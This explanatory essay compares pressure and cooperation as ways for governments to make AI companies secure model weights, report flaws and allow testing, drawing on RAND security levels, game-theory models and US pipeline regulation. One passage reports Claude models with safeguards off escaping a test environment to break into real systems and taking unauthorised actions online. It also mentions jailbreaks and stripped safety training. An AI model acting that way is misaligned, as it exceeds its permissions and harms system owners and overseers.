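# Pressure or Cooperation: How Governments Get AI Companies to Meet Security Requirements

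## What governments ask of AI companies on security, and the ways of asking

Frontier AI developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, build general-purpose AI models that are among the most capable available. Governments want these companies to guard their models against theft and misuse, report weaknesses, and let officials test what they build. A government can use a coercive strategy, threatening or imposing a penalty such as a fine, a ban or a cancelled contract. It can also use a cooperative strategy, which relies on agreement, shared information, technical help and repeated contact, without a threatened penalty. American officials earlier faced the same choice with the operators of pipelines, water systems and the power grid.

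### Model weights and the five security levels

Training a large AI model means adjusting billions of numbers, called weights, until the model's answers are good enough to use. A thief who copies the weights can run the model without paying to train it. The research organisation RAND (2024), in *Securing AI Model Weights*, cited training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Running such a model cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens, or roughly 750 words.

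The developer also has no control over how a stolen copy is used. A company can refuse dangerous requests, watch for abuse and close accounts only while the model runs on computers it controls. Training a model to refuse such requests offers little protection once someone else has the weights. Jeffrey Ladish, a former member of Anthropic's security team, described in *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights* (2024) how his research group removed the safety training from Meta's Llama 2, a model with public weights, for a few hundred dollars.

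States have reason to steal from AI companies because theft is a shortcut to a technology that may decide military and economic rank. Arnold (2025), in *High-Risk AI Models Need Military-Grade Security*, compares AI laboratories to private nuclear facilities and thinks Chinese intelligence services are very likely targeting them already. As a precedent, Ladish recalls that China stole plans for the F-35 fighter, whose intellectual property alone had cost more than $50 billion, by breaking into the less secure firms in its supply chain. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of AI model weights as of December 2025. That is weak reassurance, since the national security experts RAND interviewed said that the vast majority of the best-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public.

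A rival can also take a model's abilities without copying its weights. In distillation, it puts huge numbers of questions to the model and trains its own model on the answers. American security agencies said in September 2026 that China-based AI companies were doing this to leading US models (Townsend, 2026, *US Agencies Warn China Is Systematically Extracting Frontier AI Capabilities*).

To give companies and officials a common way to measure security, RAND interviewed 32 experts, listed 38 ways to steal model weights and estimated which kinds of attacker could carry out each. It then defined five security levels by the strongest attacker that a system can probably stop.

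| Level | Attacks the system can probably stop | Typical attackers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateur attempts | Hobbyists, and hackers who attack at random |
| 2 | Opportunistic professional attempts of moderate effort | Individual professionals, or capable groups with other priorities |
| 3 | Crime syndicates and insiders | Well-known criminal groups, industrial spies, disgruntled employees |
| 4 | Most standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | Many intelligence agencies and state-sponsored groups |
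| 5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable institutions | The few states with the greatest resources, at full effort |

At level 3, a company cuts the number of people who can reach the weights and makes them use software that resists copying. At level 4, it isolates the storage and adds hardware that caps how fast data can leave. The cap works because the weights are far larger than the model's answers. At one megabyte a second, copying a single terabyte takes more than eleven days. Level 5 goes much further. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026), in *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, plan for an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 experts, several years and up to $1 billion. Their draft calls for a network with no outside connections, in buildings that follow the government's rules for secret intelligence, and they hope to make this achievable by 2028 or 2029.

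No leading company is publicly known to be near that. In February 2024 Ladish guessed that most laboratories were between levels 2 and 3. By June 2026 the essay *Closing the AI Security Gap* (2026) put frontier companies broadly at level 3. In the latest estimate, on 4 December 2026, the Financial Times placed OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below level 3. According to Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers*, the newspaper relied on two people familiar with the security assessments, and Reuters could not verify the story. But Brianna Rosen, a former White House security official who has studied both companies, gave the same verdict on the record. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (2026) adds that Anthropic conceded in August that its defences would not stop state hackers using advanced techniques,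 and claimed that no other leading developer's would either. By RAND's definitions, then, these companies can probably keep out criminals but cannot rely on their defences to keep out Chinese state hackers.

Improving security takes time as well as money. Anthropic told reporters that it had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks and moved dozens of employees to security work, according to ynet's *חשש בארה"ב*.

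### Four different demands

Besides protection against theft, governments want safeguards against misuse by people who reach a model through an ordinary account. The usual test is whether these safeguards withstand jailbreaks, which are ways of getting a model to do what the safeguards are meant to prevent. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) found that the cost of breaking a leading model's safeguards varied more than a hundredfold between companies. A company can be good at preventing jailbreaks and bad at preventing theft, or the reverse, but theft also defeats most of the safeguards against misuse, because the thief can run the model without them.

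Governments also want companies to report the weaknesses they find and the incidents they suffer or cause. In *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) asked more than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and civil society to rank what AI security most needs. Sharing threat and incident information came second, behind a national policy to deter theft and sabotage by states.

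Finally, officials want access to models so that their own specialists can test them. In the United States, this is the job of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a small body in the Commerce Department that was called the US AI Safety Institute until 2025. In Britain, it is the job of the larger AI Security Institute.

Meeting one demand can make another harder to meet. Tests that reveal a model's dangerous behaviour can also create danger themselves. Testers often switch off a model's safeguards to learn the most it can do. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) described three incidents in which Claude models, with safeguards off for an evaluation, reached the internet through a misconfigured test environment and broke into real computer systems. Days later the British institute reported that another Claude model had taken unauthorised actions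 online during the institute's own tests.

### From a request to a ban

The mildest thing a government can do is make a request, which a company may legally decline. In September 2026 President Trump asked leading AI companies for "tremendous self-policing" under a voluntary safety pact, and by November the administration had not explained how it would check on them, according to Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026). An agreement goes further because each side writes down what it will do. CAISI tests unreleased models under such agreements.

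A government can also make security a condition of its contracts. This binds only companies that want the government's business, and a company that doesn't comply loses the sale. A binding rule applies whether or not a company sells to the government. For example, President Biden used the Defense Production Act, a law that gives the president powers over private industry, to make AI developers share the results of their safety tests. Trump later ended that requirement. A binding rule can be prescriptive, specifying the exact measures a company must take, or performance-based, specifying the result and letting the company choose the measures.

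An emergency order has the force of a rule without the months of consultation that normally come before a rule. The last method is a ban, which forbids a company to sell, export or operate a product at all. The export controls that the US government placed on two Anthropic models in June 2026 worked much like a ban.

This ranking is by legal force, which may not match how much each measure hurts a company. Losing a large contract can hurt more than a modest fine.

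Whether officials are coercing a company or cooperating with it depends on what the company expects to happen if it refuses, not on whether the request has legal force. Axios' *Inside the alternative playbook to AI regulation* describes an example from the summer of 2026. The White House called the provisions of its June order on AI and cybersecurity voluntary, and Trump had not invoked the Defense Production Act. OpenAI nevertheless negotiated with the government before the wide release of its model GPT-5.6, weeks after the action against Anthropic. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called the process productive, and the White House said it had neither approved nor disapproved the release. Although this was officially a request, OpenAI had good reason to see it as a threat, because it had just watched a competitor lose access to its market.

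The reverse can also happen. The draft standard for level 5 is detailed and largely prescriptive. Contributors include OpenAI's head of security, Anthropic's deputy head of security, former security chiefs of Google Cloud and Google DeepMind, and a former cybersecurity director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the US electronic intelligence service. The draft is not binding today, and the contributors have not necessarily endorsed it. But if Congress enacted it, the companies would face a hard rule that their own specialists had helped write.

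Officials can also combine the two strategies, requiring more of the laboratories while also helping them. In the Financial Times story, Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser, said that the laboratories "should frankly be required to do a lot more". Rosen wanted the government to give them classified threat assessments and expert help.

### Three meanings of compliance, and disclosure

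Compliance means meeting a requirement or keeping a promise, and people use the word for three different things. A company may have completed the paperwork, such as a policy, a plan or a signed certificate. It may have working security measures in place, such as filters and door locks. Or it may be preventing attacks.

Anthropic's safeguards against biological weapons show how much the first two can differ. The company adopted classifiers, programs that block answers that could help someone build such a weapon, and first released models with them in May 2025. But The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reported that one channel, which carried 133 million chats with contractors, ran without the classifiers until April 2026. An inspector who read only the policy during those eleven months would have passed the company.

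Security measures can fail even when they are in place. In April 2026 Anthropic limited its model Mythos Preview to selected users because of its hacking ability. *Closing the AI Security Gap* reports that outsiders reached the model on the day the restricted-access programme began, through access that Anthropic had given to a contractor.

The design of a rule affects which of these gaps appears. RAND warned that a company can follow every instruction in an overly flexible framework and still be insecure, and that an overly prescriptive framework can draw a company's attention away from its own weak points towards a fixed list. Governments care about prevention, which is the hardest of the three to observe. A year without a known theft may mean that the defences held or that nobody noticed a theft. Officials therefore tend to check documents, or at best inspect the measures, and infer the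 rest.

A fourth outcome is disclosure, in which a company tells the government about a weakness or an incident that officials might not otherwise learn of. Anthropic, for example, disclosed the missing classifiers in its own risk report. Disclosure is separate from compliance because it can fall while compliance rises. A company that fears punishment may carry out every measure on the list and keep quiet about whatever the list omits. The June export controls followed a warning from Amazon about a jailbreak, and other companies could take that as a reason to say less.

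### Why officials depend on the companies' experts

Governments need disclosure because they can find out little by themselves. Congress gave CAISI $10 million for the 2026 fiscal year, and its share of a loan from a federal technology fund brought its budget to about $15 million. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, estimates that the tasks the administration has given CAISI would cost $84 million a year, and that even a minimal version would need $26 million. The White House asked for $27 million for 2027. A House bill would provide $20 million, though its sponsor, Jay Obernolte, thinks CAISI needs closer to $100 million, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*.

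Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that the British institute has almost six times CAISI's funding and more than three times its staff. Associated Press puts the British budget at eight times the American one, but it leaves out the loan. With the loan counted, the two figures roughly agree.

More money would ease the hiring problem but not solve it. IFP uses about $195,000 a year, the top step of the ordinary federal pay scale, as the midpoint salary for CAISI's technical staff. In October 2025, some 600 current and former OpenAI employees reportedly sold $6.6 billion of shares, an average of $11 million each. Kevin Frazier of the Cato Institute told Axios that fewer than 1 per cent of people with doctorates in AI go into government. The White House science director, Michael Kratsios, suggested to Congress that experts might join for limited "tours of duty".

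CAISI has respected specialists, including Paul Christiano, who once led alignment work at OpenAI, but it lacks standing. No company or agency is legally required to heed its findings, as Transformer points out. The White House removed a new director after four days in April 2026, and the administration stopped the centre from publishing its assessments in June. By November it had been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence and still had no permanent head. Other agencies were in no better position. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which defends the country's critical infrastructure, had no access to Mythos Preview weeks after its release, according to IFP.

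When officials need to know how a model behaves or how a company stores its weights, they mostly ask people who work at the company. RAND developed its scale in the same way. Of the 32 experts interviewed, 14 were senior staff at frontier AI companies and six were government security specialists. Much of the information passes through informal expert networks, which are working relationships that let government and company specialists share information outside formal legal procedures.

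In return, the companies need intelligence from governments and may need help screening staff. Intelligence agencies know which foreign services are trying to steal model weights and what tools they use, but most of that knowledge is classified. Gekker and colleagues conclude that no company can handle the threat from states alone, and they want the government to share this intelligence with the companies. Thiergart and colleagues doubt that private background checks can keep out a determined state's recruits, and they leave open whether level 5 is possible without the government's help.

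## The arguments for pressure and for cooperation

Officials learn much of what they know about AI security from the companies, which gives them a reason to stay on good terms. People who favour pressure argue that a company's weak security can do far more harm to outsiders than to the company itself.

### The case for pressure

If a foreign intelligence service steals a developer's model weights, the developer still has the model and can keep selling it. If the thief uses the copy to attack a hospital or a power grid, the losses are borne by the victims, who had no say in the developer's security budget. Economists call a cost that falls on outsiders an externality. A company that considers only its own losses will spend too little on security, and the threat of a fine makes it consider some of the outsiders' losses as well.

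Companies do have their own reason to guard a model worth hundreds of millions of dollars, which is the usual reply, but that reason extends only to their own losses. It is weakest when the thief wants the model for spying or war and will never compete for the company's customers.

Security also takes time, and rivals can use that time to get ahead. When Anthropic delayed a model to improve its defences, its competitors did not have to wait. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, says competition may also lead a company to release a model whose dangerous abilities cross the company's own risk threshold, because it expects a competitor, perhaps a Chinese one, to release something similar anyway. A rule that binds every American developer removes the disadvantage against domestic rivals, but not against foreign ones. The companies could instead agree among themselves to be more careful,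 but they might break antitrust law by doing so. *Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, 2026) proposes legal protection for companies that exchange specified kinds of safety information.

Another argument for pressure is that voluntary promises lapse. At a summit in Seoul in 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish how they assess risk and not to release models above a level of risk they considered intolerable. Each company chose its own level, so each can change it. Zelikow, Cuéllar and colleagues (2024) object in *Defense Against the AI Dark Arts* that "companies should not grade their own homework."

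Yet Zelikow and colleagues, who include the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, would still begin with voluntary guidance and turn it into technical standards as research matures. They expect the courts to give the guidance some force, because judges often consider expert analysis and industry standards when deciding whether a company took reasonable care. If a government institute had found that a product's catastrophic risks far outweighed its usefulness, the maker could face damages large enough to bankrupt it. The weakness of this plan is that courts award damages only after the harm, and a bankrupt company could not pay the full amount for a catastrophe.

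The strictest position is that companies should not be allowed to develop an AI system until they have proved it safe, much as drug makers must prove a medicine safe before selling it. Some of its supporters argue that a small chance of an unlimited loss, such as human extinction, outweighs a large chance of any limited benefit. Winter and Bullock answer that research would continue in authoritarian states, and that powerful AI might itself prevent a pandemic or a nuclear war. Their first point is a stronger objection to a ban on research than to a rule requiring companies to protect model weights from theft, since better-guarded weights are harder for those states to steal.

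### The case for cooperation

The people who write rules usually know less about a company's systems than its engineers do. The political scientist John Scholz gives an example in *Cooperation, Deterrence, and the Ecology of Regulatory Enforcement* (1984). California law required a manufacturer to install a scrubber, a device that cleans exhaust gas. The company persuaded the local pollution agency that switching to a thicker oil would cut emissions more, and saved millions of dollars. Scholz also cites Eugene Bardach and Robert Kagan's warning that an inspector who faithfully enforces every regulation can miss a worse danger that isn't in the rulebook, and makes the company less willing to help find it.

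A performance-based requirement answers part of this objection, because the company picks the method. But officials then have to judge whether the company has achieved the required result, and they mostly can't when that result is preventing theft. For this reason, Zelikow and colleagues want governments to build their own capacity to test models, whether or not they adopt binding rules.

Rules also go out of date quickly. In the summer of 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, a safety bill that covered only models costing more than $100 million to train, but the governor vetoed it. Within months the Chinese company DeepSeek had built one of the best reasoning models of the time on a base model whose final training run apparently cost less than $6 million. Winter and Bullock point out that changing the threshold would have required a new bill, so they would let an agency define which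 models a law covers, since an agency can revise a definition faster. This would reduce democratic control, which they would offset with oversight by elected officials.

Their own programme is mostly cooperative, with some binding parts. The government would write voluntary security standards and make compliance a condition of its grants and contracts. It would also require developers to report on their safety tests and how they protect model weights. The Biden administration proposed such a requirement, and Winter and Bullock estimate that about five companies would each have had to send one email every few months. OpenAI and Anthropic asked for changes to the details, but no company objected to the basic idea.

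In *AI Cybersecurity Can't Wait for Washington*, Tews (2026) goes further and wants industry to lead. Her example is Project Glasswing, through which Anthropic lets selected partners use its Mythos model to find weaknesses in software. The partners had asked for strict confidentiality because they feared their findings would help attackers. By May 2026 Anthropic had decided that secrecy was more dangerous than disclosure, and it allowed partners to share findings with regulators, the maintainers of open-source software and the public. Tews thinks a federal agency would have been slower to act because it would still have been drafting comments.

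The example shows that a private company can change course quickly, but the company also decided alone how long outsiders went without the warnings. Tews herself wants the government to set minimum requirements to prevent the worst outcomes, so she disagrees with the advocates of pressure mainly about who should act first.

Close contact can also corrupt the regulator. Lancieri (2025) argues in *AI regulation* that AI companies behave strategically and sometimes try to shape the rules to serve their own interests. Officials who depend on the companies for technical knowledge are poorly equipped to notice this. One remedy is to pay independent evaluators to check the companies, although a government office still has to check the evaluators.

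The last argument for cooperation is that a threatened company hides its problems. CSET notes that even without a threat, companies may conceal a model's abilities from competitors, and may not report harmful incidents because they fear for their reputations. Fines give them another reason to stay quiet. CSET recommends that the government first share intelligence and security advice, then turn to legislation if companies do not publish essential information voluntarily.

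Specialists in AI security value this information highly. For the 2026 ranking by Gekker and colleagues, 14 people from industry, government and civil society scored possible projects for importance at a workshop, and seven other experts rated how hard each would be. The researchers then calculated cost-effectiveness, meaning importance relative to the effort needed and to how much others were already doing. Sharing threat and incident information ranked second for importance and sixth for cost-effectiveness. Only one other project, a framework for managing the risks of AI agents, reached the top ten on both lists.

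The panel's first choice, a national deterrence strategy, is aimed at foreign states, not at the companies. The lists include security standards and audits but no penalties for developers.

The panel had only fourteen people, and some of the organisers had money at stake. Three of the authors work for Irregular, which sells security tests and audits to AI companies and governments, and two are founders who own shares in it. Irregular's staff helped design the interviews and the workshop. The second most cost-effective project on the list was a set of specifications for top-level security testing, which could bring Irregular business. Another author co-founded Watertight AI, whose products monitor AI agents. The paper declares these interests, and RAND gave the declaration to independent reviewers before they read the paper. The conflict of interest is smaller for information sharing than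 for testing, since neither company's main business depends on information sharing.

### How a larger fine can buy silence

A numerical example helps show the conflict between compliance and disclosure. Suppose a rule requires a security measure that costs a company $15 million. The fine for skipping it is $100 million, and officials have a 10% chance of catching a company that does. The average fine for skipping the measure is therefore $10 million, which is less than the measure costs, so a company that cares only about money does not comply.

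The same company then discovers a separate flaw in its defences, for which officials could also fine it 100. If it reports the flaw, officials give it technical help worth 10, but there is a 0.3 chance that they also impose the fine. Reporting is therefore worth 10 − 30 = −20 on average. If the company says nothing, there is a 0.1 chance that officials find the flaw anyway and fine it. Silence is worth −10 on average, so the company does not report the flaw.

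Doubling the fine to 200 raises the average cost of skipping the measure to 20, so the company now complies. But reporting the flaw is now worth 10 − 60 = −50, compared with −20 for staying silent, so the advantage of silence has grown from 10 to 30.

| Policy | Average cost of skipping the measure | Takes the measure (cost 15)? | Value of reporting the flaw | Value of silence | Reports? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
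| Fine 100, detection 0.1 | 10 | No | −20 | −10 | No |
| Fine 200, detection 0.1 | 20 | Yes | −50 | −20 | No |
| Fine 100, detection 0.4 | 40 | Yes | −20 | −40 | Yes |
| Fine 100, detection 0.1, no fine for reported flaws | 10 | No | +10 | −10 | Yes |
| Fine 200, detection 0.1, no fine for reported flaws | 20 | Yes | +10 | −20 | Yes |

While the chance of detection stays at 0.1, no fine will get the company both to take the measure and to report. The company takes the measure only if a tenth of the fine exceeds 15, so the fine must be above 150. It reports only if the help, worth 10, outweighs the extra 0.2 chance of a fine, so the fine must be below 50.

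Better detection removes the conflict. At the old fine of 100 and a detection rate of 0.4, skipping the measure and staying silent each cost 40, while reporting still costs only 20. Any detection rate above 0.2 would be enough. This assumes that officials still fine three in ten of the companies that report. If they fined more than half, staying silent would again cost less than reporting.

Officials can detect more problems by inspecting more often or testing more models. They can also protect employees who report them, which costs far less. CSET recommends such protections, as do Winter and Bullock, because ordinary whistleblower laws mainly cover reports of illegal acts, and much of what could go wrong with AI breaks no law.

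If officials never fine a company for a flaw it reports, reporting is worth +10 to the company at any level of fine. With this protection alone, the company still skips the required measure when the fine is 100. If officials also double the fine, the company both takes the measure and reports its flaws, with no extra inspectors.

The protection has to be narrow. If it also excused the missing measure, a company could save the 15 it costs, report itself and pay no fine. A more cautious version bars officials from using a report as evidence but lets them punish whatever they find independently. A company then faces the same 0.1 chance of a fine whether or not it reports, so the help it gets makes reporting the better choice. Similarly, the centre that collects warnings from American power companies doesn't share those warnings with the staff who enforce the rules.

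Real companies also worry about customers and lawsuits. If news of the flaw would cost this company 25 in lost business, reporting under full protection would be worth 10 − 25 = −15, and it would stay silent at a fine of 100. To get the company to report, officials would also have to keep the report confidential.

### Scholz's repeated game

The example treats each decision as a single event, but officials and companies deal with each other year after year. Scholz built a model of that relationship. Each year the company either complies or evades, and the agency is either flexible or strict. The payoffs come from pollution control. Scholz roughly estimated the payoffs for mutual cooperation and mutual conflict from real cases in California, and made up those for the other two outcomes.

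| | Flexible agency | Strict agency |
|---|---|---|
| Company complies | Company pays $2 million, pollution falls by 100 tons | Company pays $4 million, pollution falls by 125 tons |
| Company evades | Company pays $1 million, pollution falls by 50 tons | Company pays $3 million, pollution falls by 75 tons |

If the company and the agency meet only once, the company does better by evading and the agency does better by being strict, whatever the other does. So the company evades and the agency is strict (bottom right), although both would prefer the top left. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

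An agency that deals with the same companies repeatedly can follow a rule known as tit for tat. It is flexible with companies that complied in the last round and strict with those that evaded. If a company starts to comply again, the agency is flexible with it in the next round.

Whether this works depends on how much weight the company gives to future costs. Scholz expresses this as a number between 0 and 1, the value today of a dollar due in the next round, allowing for the chance that there is no next round. At the time, an average industrial company's cost of capital was about 20 per cent, which Scholz translates into a value of 0.8. At that value, a company that always complies pays $2 million every round, which is worth 2 ÷ (1 − 0.8) = $10 million today. One that always evades pays $1 million in the first round and $3 million in every later round, worth $13 million today. One that alternates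 between evading and complying pays the equivalent of about $11.7 million today. Compliance is the cheapest of the three as long as the value is above 0.5.

Scholz also looked at what lowers this threshold. In another example, it falls from 0.67 to 0.23 if the agency lets cooperative companies use methods that are 10 per cent cheaper. Fines lower it too, but only if cooperative companies can expect smaller ones. Raising every company's expected fine by the same amount has no effect. For an agency that wants lasting cooperation, the difference between how it treats cooperative and uncooperative companies matters more than the size of the largest fine.

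AI fits the model well in one respect. Few companies build frontier models, so officials can deal with each of them often. Scholz contrasts the federal workplace safety agency, which had one inspector for every 1,515 sites and a reputation for strictness, with California's more cooperative milk and dairy division, which had one for every 63.

In other respects, tit for tat fits AI security poorly. It requires the agency to find out what the company did. If this takes two years instead of one, the value of the next round falls from 0.8 to 0.64. If it takes four years, the value falls to about 0.41, below the threshold of 0.5, and the company does better by evading. An agency that never finds out gets no cooperation from a company that cares only about costs. Officials who cannot tell whether a company's defences are working are in nearly the same position.

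The model also applies only if a company expects to face the same officials under roughly the same rules. Scholz notes that companies near bankruptcy care little about later rounds. A developer that believes the next year will decide the race for AI may also care little about them. It also cannot count on steady treatment from an agency that lost a new director after four days.

The agency can also undermine cooperation. If it punishes a company that has complied, the company ends up in the top right corner, which Scholz calls harassment. In *Locked Down*, Leicht fears something like this in Washington. Leicht argues that AI companies go along with informal requests because they are afraid of what the administration would otherwise do, and that officials who felt left out have overreacted with export controls. Leicht expects such restrictions to begin as overreach, soften after protests and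 then remain in force, and therefore calls for legislation soon and for outside evaluators with real authority.

The opposite failure is capture. In the pollution example, suppose that going easy on companies brings the agency political support worth more to it than 25 tons of pollution. The agency will then be flexible whatever the companies do, so they will evade every year.

### Responsive regulation

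Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite turned a similar idea into advice for regulators in their book *Responsive Regulation* (1992). Officials should begin with persuasion, even when they could punish. If a company refuses to comply, they move to a warning, then to a fine, and finally to suspending or cancelling its licence. When the company starts to cooperate, officials step back down. Ayres and Braithwaite drew this as a pyramid because most cases should end at the bottom. The severe penalties at the top make persuasion credible.

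Scholz assumed that companies only want to minimise their costs. Braithwaite thought that many also want to act responsibly, and that early punishment can destroy this motive. In 1990, Braithwaite observed that he and Scholz had started from opposite views of human motivation, yet both recommended regulation that is "contingently tough and forgiving".

Both approaches depend on punishing companies that keep cheating. Scholz cites Chester Bowles, who ran American price controls during the Second World War and estimated that about 20 per cent of firms would obey any rule, 5 per cent would never obey, and the other 75 per cent would obey if they believed the government would punish the 5 per cent. These figures were an administrator's guess, and they don't carry over directly to an industry with a handful of developers, where 5 per cent is less than one company. But the reasoning still applies,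 because each developer can see how officials treat the others.

An enforcement pyramid also needs steps between persuasion and the harshest penalties. American officials have had few options between politely asking an AI company to comply and threatening it with the loss of a contract or a market. A company that gives in to such a threat may be responding to a penalty far larger than its offence warrants, and it learns little about how officials would respond to a smaller refusal.

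### Three field studies

The strongest evidence for detection comes from workplace safety. Comparing inspected workplaces with others is usually misleading, because inspectors tend to go where something has already gone wrong. But California chose some workplaces for inspection at random. *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 of these with 409 similar workplaces that were eligible but not chosen.

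In testimony to Congress, Levine (2012) said that the inspected firms had 9 per cent fewer injuries and 26 per cent lower workers' compensation costs than the control group. Because the comparison measured injuries, it is better evidence of prevention than a count of completed forms. The researchers also found no harm to employment, wages, sales, credit ratings or the firms' chances of survival, which weakens the claim that inspections must damage business. But an inspector brings both advice and the possibility of a penalty, and the comparison cannot separate their effects.

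The study supports inspecting AI companies more than it supports larger fines, but it doesn't show how much inspections would help. Injuries are common enough to count across hundreds of workplaces, but thefts of model weights are rare and may go unnoticed. There are also too few frontier developers to divide into random groups. Finally, a hidden weakness in an AI company's network is harder to recognise than an unguarded machine, and few officials could find one.

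In *A Fine is a Price*, Gneezy and Rustichini (2000) show how a fine can fail. They followed ten private day-care centres in Haifa, Israel, for 20 weeks in 1998. For the first four weeks they only counted the parents who collected their children late. Then six centres, chosen at random, began charging 10 shekels (about $2.70) per child for a delay of ten minutes or more, while the other four charged nothing. The six centres dropped the fine at the start of the seventeenth week.

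Before the fine, the six centres averaged 8 late pickups a week each. While it was in force they averaged about 16, and in the four weeks after it ended nearly 19. The other four centres stayed between about 8 and 10 throughout. Gneezy and Rustichini suggest that parents had been unsure what would happen if they were late too often, learned from the fine that the worst consequence was a small charge, and remembered this after the fine ended.

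An AI company might likewise treat a small fine as the price of skipping a security measure. A published maximum could even reassure a company that had feared something worse. But the result does not show that fines in general fail. Gneezy and Rustichini expect that a very large fine would have stopped parents from coming late. The teachers also saw every late parent, so the experiment did not test penalties for violations that might go undetected. And parents who feel guilty about keeping a teacher waiting differ greatly from a corporation with a legal department.

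Research on American factories comes closest to the AI companies' situation, because it concerns firms that promise to police themselves. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) reduces or waives some penalties for companies that report their own violations and commit to continuing self-regulation. *Virtue or Else*, in the Stanford Social Innovation Review, describes Jodi Short and Michael Toffel's study of hundreds of industrial facilities subject to the Clean Air Act between 1993 and 2003. Facilities that audited themselves improved their compliance when regulators watched them closely, but those that began to police themselves only after the EPA had threatened to punish them did not. Short's explanation is that a threat leads companies to focus on not getting caught rather than on being honest.

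Inspections also seem to encourage disclosure. Facilities were more likely to report themselves if regulators had recently inspected or prosecuted them, as the worked example predicts when the chance of detection rises. *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up* (Toffel and Short, 2011) found that firms which reported violations and promised to police themselves went on to improve both their compliance and their environmental performance. An earlier version of the paper found strong evidence of fewer accidental toxic releases only among facilities with clean records, not among those with a history of problems.

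These results support leniency towards companies that report problems, provided that officials keep watching them and know their past record. They are less reliable than the results of the randomised inspections, because the facilities chose whether to come forward. The EPA could also send inspectors to a factory and take its owner to court, whereas CAISI tests models by agreement and cannot punish anyone. An AI company that promises to police itself therefore has less reason to expect that officials will notice if it stops.

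## Pipeline operators, from voluntary guidelines to emergency orders

The Transportation Security Administration (TSA) has used both strategies with American pipeline companies. TSA, part of the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), is best known for screening airline passengers, but it also oversees the security of more than 2.7 million miles of pipeline carrying oil, gas and other hazardous products. Until 2021 it asked operators to protect their computer systems but did not require them to. That year a criminal cyberattack cut off fuel to much of the East Coast, and TSA began issuing orders.

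### The voluntary years

TSA could have regulated pipeline security much earlier. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Pipeline Cybersecurity* (2022), a 2007 law directed the agency to write binding rules, and to inspect and enforce, if it judged such rules appropriate. TSA instead chose what it called structured oversight, in which it published voluntary guidelines, reviewed companies' security plans and visited their most important sites.

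In *Impacts of Emergency Authority Cybersecurity Regulations on the Transportation Sector*, senior TSA officials Gorman and Lorincz (2024) told Congress that the agency still depends heavily on close collaboration with industry. At the same hearing, Kimberly Denbow of the American Gas Association, which represents more than 200 gas companies, defended the voluntary approach. She thought oil and gas pipelines differ too much for one set of rules, and TSA's pipeline specialists had learned how individual systems worked. After Chinese hackers targeted pipelines between 2011 and 2013, TSA and the companies developed a pipeline cybersecurity assessment and helped write an industry standard for control systems.

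The Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's auditor, was less impressed. GAO's *Critical Infrastructure Protection* (2018) examined the 100 pipeline systems that TSA considered most at risk and found that the operators of at least 34 had identified no critical facilities. TSA did its site reviews at critical facilities, so an operator that identified none had little reason to expect a visit. GAO attributed these omissions partly to vague definitions in the guidelines, so some may have been honest mistakes.

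TSA lacked the staff and information to correct them. Its pipeline security branch had shrunk from 14 staff in 2013 to one in 2014. TSA had last updated its ranking of the riskiest pipelines in 2014, using 2010 figures for how much each one carried. Officials treated the threat to every pipeline as equal because they lacked the information to rate each one separately. For five years TSA had not tracked whether companies acted on the recommendations from its reviews of their security plans.

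The guidelines may have helped the companies that took them seriously, but TSA could not have identified them. The voluntary approach failed without enough staff, which doesn't prove that a well-staffed version would have failed too. Denbow's association had publicly objected when TSA replaced its pipeline specialists with generalists.

TSA accepted all ten of GAO's recommendations and had rebuilt part of its staff by 2021. But in May 2021, the month of the attack, its own workforce assessment found that it still lacked people qualified in cybersecurity and needed 41 per cent more staff for its pipeline work.

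### The Colonial Pipeline attack and the two directives

A criminal group called DarkSide attacked Colonial Pipeline's business computers with ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays. According to GAO's *Critical Infrastructure Protection* (2021), the company then disconnected some of the systems that monitor and control the pipeline so that the attack would not spread to them. About 5,500 miles of pipeline shut down for a week, and drivers queued for fuel.

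TSA responded with two security directives under an emergency power that lets it act without advance notice or public comment, according to DHS's *Ratification of Security Directive* (2021). Such a directive lapses after 90 days unless the Transportation Security Oversight Board ratifies it. The board's seven members come from DHS, other departments and the White House's National Security Council, so this check lies entirely within the executive branch. The board met on 4 August to consider the July directive, agreed unanimously that it should stand, and ratified it on 17 August, according to DHS.

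The May directive took effect on 28 May 2021 and applied to about 100 operators whose systems TSA had designated as critical. Each had to name a cybersecurity coordinator whom TSA could reach at any hour, and report incidents to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) within 12 hours. Operators had been free to ignore TSA's guidelines, but now they had to compare their practices with the guidelines, list the gaps and set a timetable for closing them.

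The July directive went much further, requiring specific defences against ransomware and other known threats, a plan for recovering from an attack, and a yearly review of each company's network design. *TSA Issues Second Security Directive for "Critical" Pipelines and LNG Facilities* (2021), a note to clients from the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, reports that TSA sent the text directly to operators and restricted its disclosure. This hid the list of defences from attackers but also prevented outside engineers from pointing out mistakes.

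### What the companies and the senators objected to

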